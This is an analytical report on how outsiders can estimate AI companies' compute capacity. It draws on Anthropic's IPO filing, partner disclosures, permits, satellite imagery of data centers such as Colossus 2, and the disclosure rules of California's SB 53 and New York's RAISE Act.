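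The most reliable figures are for past spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The total for 2025 was $7.33 billion, which puts the second half of that year at about $5.0 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports spending of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, so spending rose by about two-thirds from one quarter to the next.

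The S-1 is also informative about future capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the main contracts:

| Partner | Chips | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 and more from 2027 | Only on default |
| Google and other TPU providers | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
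| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only on a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only on a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only on a serious breach or for undelivered capacity |
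| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | In part |
| AMD | AMD MI450 | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Only on a serious breach by AMD |

A rival can use these disclosures to build a rough timeline. Microsoft's minimum payments begin in November 2026, Anthropic expects full capacity from SpaceXAI in December, and the first AMD chips and more of Broadcom's TPUs follow in 2027. Anthropic links its current growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, so its 2026 contracts give some idea of its position in 2027 and 2028.

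The SpaceXAI line also shows how quickly a filing can go out of date. The contract in SpaceX's June filing was for $1.25 billion a month, but by October further deals had raised the monthly payment at full delivery to about $3.1 billion. At the same rent per chip, that would pay for about 800,000 GPUs instead of 325,000. The true number may be lower if the added chips are newer models, which rent for more.

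Tom's Hardware estimates that five of these contracts will cost Anthropic $103 billion a year on average once the partners have delivered everything. The annual amounts below add up to that estimate. SpaceXAI's full monthly rate comes to about $37 billion a year. Dividing each of the other amounts by its term gives $32 billion a year for Broadcom, $16 billion for Google, $11 billion for Amazon and $7 billion for Microsoft. The actual payments will start low and rise, and the total excludes interest on the Broadcom leases.

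It's much harder to say how many chips $103 billion a year will rent. At the rental price in SpaceX's June filing, it would rent 2.2 million GPUs. But Anthropic says computing capacity it buys at short notice typically costs more per unit, so its long contracts with Google and Amazon probably buy more capacity per dollar than the SpaceX price implies.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic names four families of chips (Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs) but gives neither the share of each nor its capacity in gigawatts. An analyst who knew the gigawatts could estimate capacity without knowing the prices, and one who knew only the chip shares could at least apply a separate price to each family. Even the payments to Amazon cover several kinds of chip and are not broken down by kind.

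The October filing also omitted figures that a prospectus would normally include. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* describes the total of Anthropic's commitments as redacted, though the company said that some of the spending would fall before the end of 2030 and substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Tom's Hardware found that the table of contractual obligations and the third-quarter revenue were also blank.

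Most of these blanks were probably placeholders. Companies often publish an S-1 with gaps and fill them in by amendment before they set the share price. Redactions are mostly in the contracts that companies attach to a filing as exhibits. The SEC lets companies black out terms, often unit prices, that they treat as confidential and that are not material to investors. The chip shares and gigawatts are neither placeholders nor redactions, because no rule required Anthropic to disclose them.

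The filing also describes Anthropic's strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also points out that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The cash is useful evidence for a Chinese analyst who suspects that American companies exaggerate their plans. It would not cover all the contracts, but it would cover more than a year of payments even at $103 billion a year.

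### Why the totals range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion

The lowest published total is $518 billion, from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. IBTimes UK describes the Reuters figure as at least $518 billion over a decade, which is far more plausible than the one-year period given elsewhere. About 80% of the total was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says that Anthropic planned to spend the $518 billion in the coming year. That can't be right, because it is 29 times the company's annualized first-half spending of about $18 billion.

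The Wall Street Journal saw a later draft in October. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* relays the Journal's figure of over $600 billion, with another $150 billion possible. Some contracts were smaller in that draft than in the public filing a few weeks later. Microsoft's, for example, rose from $31 billion to $44.9 billion.

The same public filing then led to two different totals. Forlini adds $125–150 billion of later capacity to $417 billion of other agreements, for a total of $542–567 billion. Tom's Hardware adds up every contract in the table above and gets $782–807 billion. Its sum mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, and it includes the whole SpaceXAI contract, which Anthropic can leave from early 2027. Without that contract and the estimated TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, the sum falls to about $537 billion, close to the Reuters figure.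 The match is partly coincidental because the Reuters figure came from an older set of contracts.

The highest total is $900.9 billion, at least $94 billion more than the sum of the named contracts. In October, Anthropic mentioned other deals without describing them, and these could account for the difference.

The date of a spending estimate matters as much as its method, because a figure from spring 2026 would have been badly out of date by autumn. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Before the filing became public, Anthropic signed about $245 billion in new minimum commitments, this time including leases.

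Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners provide sites and Anthropic leases the equipment. Tom's Hardware reports $161.2 billion of rent to Broadcom. Both figures are for five-year leases and exclude interest, so they may well overlap, and adding them could count the same machines twice.

The total is less useful to a rival than its size suggests, because part of it is for chips that haven't been made yet, at prices that may change, for use as late as 2045. The half-year expense is smaller, but it covers machines that already exist.

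### From dollars to chip-hours

An analyst who wants to know how much hardware Anthropic uses for research has to start by separating it from the hardware that answers customers. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource" for every kind of work and has not said how it divides it up. Tom's Hardware therefore estimates it by subtraction:

$8.95 billion (all compute) − $2.38 billion (serving customers) − $0.64 billion (free users) = $5.93 billion

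The $2.38 billion is Anthropic's reported cost of revenue, which may include some costs other than compute. The $0.64 billion is an upper estimate. Both amounts may be too large, so the remainder, which covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, is a minimum.

The next step is to divide by a price:

chip-hours = dollars ÷ price per chip-hour

average number of chips = chip-hours ÷ hours in the period

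At an assumed $2 per H100-equivalent hour, $5.93 billion buys about 3 billion hours. The first half of 2026 had 181 days, or 4,344 hours, so this is the work of about 680,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. The result moves in inverse proportion to the price:

| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Hours | Average number of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 5.9 billion | 1,370,000 |
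| $1.50 | 4.0 billion | 910,000 |
| $2.00 | 3.0 billion | 680,000 |
| $3.00 | 2.0 billion | 460,000 |
| $4.00 | 1.5 billion | 340,000 |

The accounting figure is accurate to the nearest million dollars, but the estimate of chips can be off by a factor of two in either direction because outsiders don't know the average price. The estimate may be too low if a large customer on a ten-year contract pays well below the market rate, or if TPUs and Trainium chips cost less than Nvidia's for the same computing speed. It may be too high because the $5.93 billion also covers storage, networking and ordinary processors.

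The average also does not show the growth during the period. If the research share was the same in both quarters, at $2 an hour Anthropic had about 510,000 H100-equivalents for this work in the first quarter and 850,000 in the second. The second-quarter figure is the better guide to what it could do in the summer.

Anthropic paid for these hours but may not have used them all. The company records the expense as capacity becomes available, regardless of demand, so an idle chip costs as much as one training a model. Even a correct count of hours would not give the training compute of any one model, because experiments use some of them.

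### OpenAI through its partners

OpenAI has also confidentially submitted a draft S-1 but has postponed its listing until 2027. Until then, outsiders have to piece together its commitments from the filings of its suppliers and shareholders.

In May 2026, while Anthropic was still private, the SpaceX filing disclosed the monthly rent Anthropic pays it as a supplier, five months before Anthropic published its own accounts. Shareholders' filings can also reveal a private company's finances. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, found $8.0 billion of Anthropic's financing in the quarterly report of Amazon, a shareholder, along with a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute.

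OpenAI's partners have made similar disclosures. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue, or about $280 billion. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has disclosed contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion. Unlike Anthropic's S-1, a current report that the chipmaker AMD filed in October 2025 gives figures in gigawatts. AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of its chips, starting with 1 GW in the second half of 2026.

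Microsoft's accounts also allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's losses, because Microsoft has to record its share of them. That share reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025. Microsoft owned between a quarter and a third of OpenAI around then, so OpenAI must have lost roughly $9 billion to $12 billion in the quarter. However, this loss is different from OpenAI's spending on compute, and it may include accounting charges like those that make up most of Anthropic's loss.

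These figures can't be added into a total, because Microsoft's is in dollars and AMD's is in gigawatts. The AMD chips may also end up in a data center that OpenAI rents from another partner, whose own filing would count them again. Only OpenAI knows how it divides the capacity between training and serving customers, so its partners can't report the split. OpenAI would not have to disclose it in an S-1, but an outsider could use the filing to attempt the same subtraction that Tom's Hardware made for Anthropic.

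## Announcements, permits and satellite images

Company accounts include dollar amounts and occasionally gigawatts, but rarely an address. Outsiders use company announcements, local government records and satellite images to find out what has been built at a particular site. Colossus 2, the Memphis site where SpaceX is training Grok 5, is well documented in all three, but these sources have often conflicted.

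The project began on March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse and 100 acres of neighboring land. The site had 119 large cooling units by August 22, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI chips and data centers. Anyone with a sharp enough photograph could have counted them five months before xAI announced that the site was running.

### Gigawatts announced and gigawatts built

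In January 2026 xAI presented Colossus 2 as the world's first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster. The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches world’s first Gigawatt AI supercluster* reported this as fact and added that the site would reach 1.5 GW by April. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Colossus 2* (2026), puts its IT power that January at 239 MW, or about 335 MW including cooling and electrical losses.

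The same entry gives 490 MW of IT power in early April and 946 MW in mid-June, so the site's total facility power probably passed 1 GW between those dates. xAI had announced the milestone three to five months early. A Chinese analyst who believed the announcement would have overestimated the site's power threefold in January, while one who dismissed it and stopped checking would have underestimated it by a larger factor in June.

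Readers can mistake planned capacity for built capacity even when their source separates the two. Heffernan writes in *SpaceX* that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has 1,632 MW "live", citing Epoch AI's database, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives that figure as the projection for 2028. Cleanview lists Colossus 2 as "operating" with a capacity of 1,563 MW, which is close to what Epoch AI expects there in early 2027. OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico is planned for 1,750 MW, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists its current capacity as zero because the site had no finished roofs or working cooling in June 2026.

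Announcements about construction progress can be wrong as well. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the end of the "initial project phase" to December 2026.

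Still, companies sometimes announce details that photographs can't show, especially which chips they have installed. On September 25, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips (both recent Nvidia models). According to Heffernan's account of the post, Musk expected another 220,000 within a week, 220,000 more in November and, with luck, a final 220,000 by late December, which would bring the site's total to 1.21 million. Local records and images make it possible to check whether such a number is realistic.

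### Permits, utilities and shell companies

A company can choose when to announce a data center, but it needs permits before it can lawfully build or run one. Epoch AI uses AI tools to search local governments' online databases for these permits, and a Chinese analyst could do the same just as easily. Permit applications may include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Tax agreements sometimes help too, and Epoch AI points to one that the data center developer Crusoe signed for its Goodnight site.

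The backup generators listed in an air permit can often run the whole site in a blackout, so an analyst can estimate the site's peak power from their total capacity. This estimate is becoming less reliable because more of the largest AI sites have backup capacity well below their peak power.

Companies also need air permits for gas turbines, but the Memphis permit records have not reliably shown what was on site. At the older Colossus 1 site, according to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. By October, a satellite image showed 12. Cleanview estimates the capacity of those 12 at about 16.5 MW each, or 198 MW in total. Adding 300 MW from the grid gives the site roughly 500 MW.

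For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. Someone who searched only Tennessee's records would have found a data center with no visible source of power. Mississippi's records are also confusing. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that the state issued a permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW, but in July 2026 the company reportedly agreed to remove 69 turbines over the following year. The 41 appear to be the permanent plant, and the 69 a separate group of temporary turbines that powered the site in the meantime.

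Construction can also start before a permit covers it. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*, a Russian trade press report, describes a notice from Mississippi's environmental regulator in October 2026. The regulator alleged that earthworks on three SpaceX sites had begun before the state's stormwater permit covered them, and sought up to $25,000 for each day of violation, about $6.1 million in all. At the maximum rate, that is 244 days of violations, or an average of 81 per site. If the regulator is right, an analyst relying only on permits would have learned of the work nearly three months late on average.

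Utilities can be more helpful. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a Google Earth image of Colossus 1, marked with an 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW one. A later image showed another substation about the same size as the 150 MW one, so an outsider could infer another 150 MW of capacity. In May 2025 the utility confirmed that xAI had asked for that amount. Grid operators also publish some information about large new loads.

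None of this would have helped much with Colossus 2, which still had no utility power when Cleanview described it in 2026. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power company, announced the grid connection only late that year. Musk said the connection would bring "almost a gigawatt", but according to Skidmore, the utility did not confirm the figure or say how much power was immediately available.

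The name on a document may not identify the company behind the project. SpaceX deals with the Mississippi regulator through a subsidiary, MZX Tech LLC, and Meta's company for Hyperion is Laidley LLC. Developers also commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements while they negotiate over land, taxes and power, so officials may know the company's identity for months without being free to publish it.

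This kind of secrecy usually delays discovery of the owner rather than preventing it. Epoch AI read in the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, and found large buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana because the company had reused its design. Matching building designs doesn't reveal a tenant who rents space in someone else's building.

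### From a photograph to megawatts

Epoch AI usually learns that a site exists from news reports, company announcements, social media or other databases. It finds some sites by accident. Its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of the buildings of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

Satellite images can then help date the construction. New Sentinel-2 images appear frequently, but each pixel is ten meters across, so they show only cleared land, roofs and other large changes. For finer detail, Epoch AI buys existing images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus or orders new ones. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At an assumed $100 per square kilometer and five square kilometers per site, photographing 99 sites every month would cost about $600,000 a year, which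 a government could easily afford.

An AI data center looks much like a warehouse from above, but it has rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and usually a substation nearby. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

The cooling units also give the best estimate of power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the owner has little reason to pay for much more cooling than the chips need. In images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, an analyst can identify the type of unit, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans. Epoch AI compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a formula that predicts the cooling capacity of a unit from its appearance. The rest is arithmetic:

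IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling units also have to remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

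A Google building in Omaha shows how accurate this can be. It has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the prediction.

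Estimating power from cooling equipment works badly when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small to use that much power. The cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

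### The chip count at Colossus 2

Epoch AI's image from September 8, 2025 shows 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, two more than SemiAnalysis counted in August. Both organizations estimated the total cooling capacity at around 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW per chiller. SemiAnalysis estimated that this was enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips.

SpaceX's S-1 later confirmed that number. It lists a first group of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power", a second group of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s with over 400 MW. Epoch AI matched each group to an image and now uses the company's numbers, which it checks against the cooling estimate.

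It takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers. It multiplies that by 1.14 to get IT power, which also includes networking and other equipment outside the servers. Each chip performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 2.53 H100-equivalents.

| Epoch AI's reading | Chips | Server power | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
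| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

If this reading of "compute power" is right, the S-1's figure of 1.0 GW for both Memphis sites corresponds to about 1.14 GW of IT power.

The images support the June figure, but slightly less closely than Epoch AI suggests. It estimates that the visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, and takes this as confirmation that the expansion was finished. It compares these estimates with the 830 MW figure, which is server power. The correct comparison is with 946 MW of IT power, which makes the cooling estimate 10% too low and the turbine estimate 5% too low, still a good result for estimates made from satellite images.

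Without the S-1, an outsider would have had to guess the chip model. Epoch AI does this from the company's known purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale, and then estimates the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

At 850 MW, the estimate is 489,000 chips if each draws 1,000 watts and 349,000 if each draws 1,400 watts. SpaceX says the actual number was at least 440,000. Assuming the wrong chip could therefore have caused a larger error than misjudging the cooling, and it would also have affected the assumed speed of each chip.

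Musk forecasts 1.21 million chips by late December. In June the site used about 2.15 kilowatts of IT power per chip, and at that rate they would need 2.6 GW. Even if Musk's "almost a gigawatt" is right, the permitted turbines and the new grid connection together provide only about 2.2 GW, and cooling needs some of that. Unless SpaceX has power that isn't in these records, not all of the chips could run at full load. Skidmore expects two more buildings to take the site to 1.7 GW.

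Epoch AI's database lagged behind construction at Colossus 2 for months. On November 27, 2026, it still listed the site at 946 MW, though Musk had put it at 550,000 chips in September. Three days later the database listed 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, making Colossus 2 the largest known AI data center by power, ahead of New Carlisle. The new figures correspond to about 584,000 chips, close to Musk's September count but far below the 990,000 he had forecast for the end of November. Part of the gap may come from counting different buildings, since Musk includes sites in Southaven under the name Colossus 2.

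SpaceX had obviously not installed 300 MW of equipment in three days. The entry changes when someone analyzes new evidence, so anyone relying on the free data sees the site as it was weeks or months earlier. This delay matters because the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

### How far to trust the estimates

A cooling unit removes more heat when its fans turn faster or the outside air is cooler, and manufacturers quote capacities for different conditions. Depending on the operating conditions, the true capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts.

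In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. In the two cases where Epoch AI found the true cooling capacity, the model's estimates were nearly perfect. Epoch AI states a wider error range, a factor of 1.4, which is reasonable because it had adjusted the model to reduce its errors on the same reference data. The model could do worse on a new type of cooling, as it did on Fairwater.

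Power estimates are more reliable for a site with several sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power for each building at Stargate Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

SpaceX's quarterly report provides another check. According to Heffernan, it gives a "nameplate compute draw" of 1.4 GW for the company's AI business at the end of June 2026. This is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each draws. Epoch AI's estimates of server power at the two Colossus sites total about 1.13 GW. SpaceX's figure is 24% higher, which is within the stated error range, and may include chips installed but not yet running.

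Forecasts have been less accurate than estimates of existing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 and that Meta's Prometheus would do so in May. Colossus 2 was two to four months late. Prometheus still hadn't reached 1 GW at the end of November, when it had 676 MW of IT power, or roughly 810 MW in total with the overhead Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers. Epoch AI has also moved its forecast for the completion of Fairwater in Wisconsin from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. A Chinese planner relying on these forecasts would have expected American capacity sooner than it arrived.

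In November 2025, when the database covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI had found 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Press reports often mention this figure, which readers could mistake for the share that the database misses. By December 3, 2026, the share found had reached 46%. The wide interval around that figure comes from the estimate of the world's total chips and has little to do with how well Epoch AI knows the sites it has found. The database also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

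The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about what satellite images can do alone. Its guide recommends them mainly for following construction, from site clearing through foundations, steel and roofing to the installation of cooling. Before the roof goes on, an image may even show how many rows of racks the building will hold. The guide describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding unknown data centers or watching finished ones. Epoch AI's discoveries don't really contradict this, since it generally started with a county or company name. The two sources also aren't independent, because the guide's author worked on Epoch AI's satellite images.

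Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing capacity, argued in late 2024 that it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from images. Judging by Colossus 2, they were probably too pessimistic about power. They were right about the type of chip, since that information had to come from SpaceX and Musk.

SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but it sells its full model to companies and publishes only selected results. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a SemiAnalysis ranking led by two groups of Google campuses, around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. The Columbus group has more than 1 GW of computing equipment, of which about 500 MW is for AI. Epoch AI's top five includes neither group, because Epoch counts only AI hardware and generally treats buildings more than 10 kilometers apart as separate sites. SemiAnalysis' grouping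 may be more useful for estimating how large a training run Google could do, since companies increasingly train models across several campuses. It isn't publicly known whether any Chinese organization buys SemiAnalysis' full model.

### What China's own satellites add

Chang Guang Satellite Technology, based in the northeastern province of Jilin, operates more than a hundred satellites under the name Jilin-1. People's Daily Online's *長光衛星、170以上の国・地域にリモートセンシング情報サービスを提供* (2026) reports that it serves customers in over 170 countries and regions. According to Apollo Mapping's *Jilin-1 Satellite*, a reseller's page, the sharpest images have pixels of 30 centimeters, just good enough to count the fans on a chiller. (Apollo Mapping has also supplied Epoch AI with images of Abilene, taken by Airbus.)

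Jilin-1 can also take color photographs at night and videos of up to two minutes, both with pixels of 92 centimeters or more. Night images might show whether builders are working around the clock. The videos are too coarse to show small fans, but a 5.5-meter fan like those in Omaha would be about six pixels wide, and an analyst could conceivably see whether it was turning.

The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced sanctions against Chang Guang on May 8, 2026. The department accused it of photographing US and allied military facilities in response to Iranian requests during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also sanctioned The Earth Eye, which it accused of supplying images to Iran, and MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou that had published annotated images of American forces. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran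 Ties* predicted that the sanctions would have little practical effect. Chang Guang had been under earlier US sanctions since December 2023, and these evidently hadn't stopped its satellites from operating.

Some of MizarVision's pictures may have come from Western satellites. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, cites an analyst who found that the pictures' resolution matched that of American and European satellites, and a MizarVision representative said the company used both Western and Chinese suppliers. A Chinese company can buy or license a foreign image, which could include one of Memphis, and add its own labels.

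So China doesn't need Jilin-1 for an ordinary look at an American data center. Its own satellites would matter if Western companies stopped selling images. In April 2026 the US government asked American providers to withhold images of the Middle East, and Planet Labs restricted access to those taken since March 9, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. Washington could make a similar request about data centers, and Jilin-1 could keep photographing them. China could also use Jilin-1 to look more often than Epoch AI does. Epoch's August entry for Colossus 2 relied on five high-resolution images, the latest from June 23. Using Jilin-1 would also keep foreign sellers from learning which buildings interested Chinese analysts.

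There is no known published Chinese analysis of satellite images of American AI sites. MizarVision's work on American bases shows that Chinese companies have the skills to produce one, and Epoch AI has used the same method on Huawei's Horinger site in China. A Chinese institute may see little point in repeating work that it can download for free, and the military would not publish its own.

### Full buildings, unknown work

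A finished building may not contain any chips. In June 2026, a building at CoreWeave's Helios site in Texas, which OpenAI is to use, had its roof, cooling and generators in place. But Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* lists the site at 0 MW, because construction was continuing around the building and CoreWeave probably needed time to install the chips.

Signs of operation can be faint. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* notes odd colors on a few fans at a Meta site. Satellite cameras often record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a turning fan can leave colored fringes in the image. Epoch AI still counted the site as 0 MW because a few moving fans may only be undergoing tests.

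Thermal cameras give better evidence. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released one with 3.5-meter pixels of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and says it shows activity in the cooling systems and substations. SynMax, another commercial tracker, uses thermal cameras on drones to confirm which parts of a Stargate site are running, but someone has to fly the drone nearby. Thermal images can show that chips are running, but not whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions, because both give off heat.

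Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, but the change of tenant was not visible in a satellite image from June 15. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* notes "no major changes" since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building.

Several companies share the chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a programming tool. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Cursor used the site for part of the training of its Composer model, and Reflection AI, a developer of open models, signed up for GB300 chips there in June 2026. Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October. At least four companies therefore share an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and some of those chips run models for customers. Images don't show how much of the computing power each company uses.

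Musk has said publicly what two newer sites in Southaven are for. One is a former police and fire training ground, which he calls Gun Range, and the other is a warehouse that once stored canned meat, which he calls Spam. Together they are to hold about 420,000 GB300 chips. ServerNews reports that Gun Range is for training and Spam is for inference, a difference that satellite images could not have shown.

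## What transparency laws make public

Musk did not have to say which of the Southaven buildings is for training. Since January 2026, however, laws for AI developers have required the largest ones to publish documents about their models. California's law came first, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has passed a third. The European Union's AI Act also applies to American companies that offer models in Europe. Each of these laws requires companies to disclose some information to the public and some only to officials.

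### California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, regardless of how capable it is, although the term usually implies high capability. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, and is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

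Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither list of requirements includes compute, the number of chips or the training location.

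Large developers also have to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including the capability levels at which they consider a model dangerous, their safeguards, and how they protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The size of training runs isn't one of the ten.

A company must publish the model report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, so it can train a model for months and use it internally without publishing anything about it. About every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymized, aggregated information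 about incidents. The summaries are about risk, so even they may omit how much compute a model used.

A developer can black out parts of its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. No official has to approve a redaction in advance, so the company is the first to judge what would harm national security.

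The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That gives a Chinese reader some reason to trust the risk assessments. But an exaggerated chip count would probably not break this rule unless it misled people about risk, whereas in a prospectus it could lead investors to sue.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. Those records would have shown who was using the chips, which satellite images can't show, but only the operators and the state would have had access to them.

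### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a law in 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds, model report items and grounds for redaction as SB 53. It requires companies' safety frameworks to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires companies only to describe their approach. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

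Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open and that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must use it by January 1. A registration lists the company's names and addresses and, if it is private, anyone who owns 5% or more. The office will publish a list of registered developers without the names of their contact people. The law appears to let the office publish the owners but doesn't clearly require it.

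The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use remain confidential. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says they are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The clause that exempts them from public records requests refers to assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California's equivalent duty is in the section that corresponds to 1421, so New York's drafters probably copied the reference without updating it. A court would most likely read the clause as they intended, and the general exemption for trade secrets might apply anyway.

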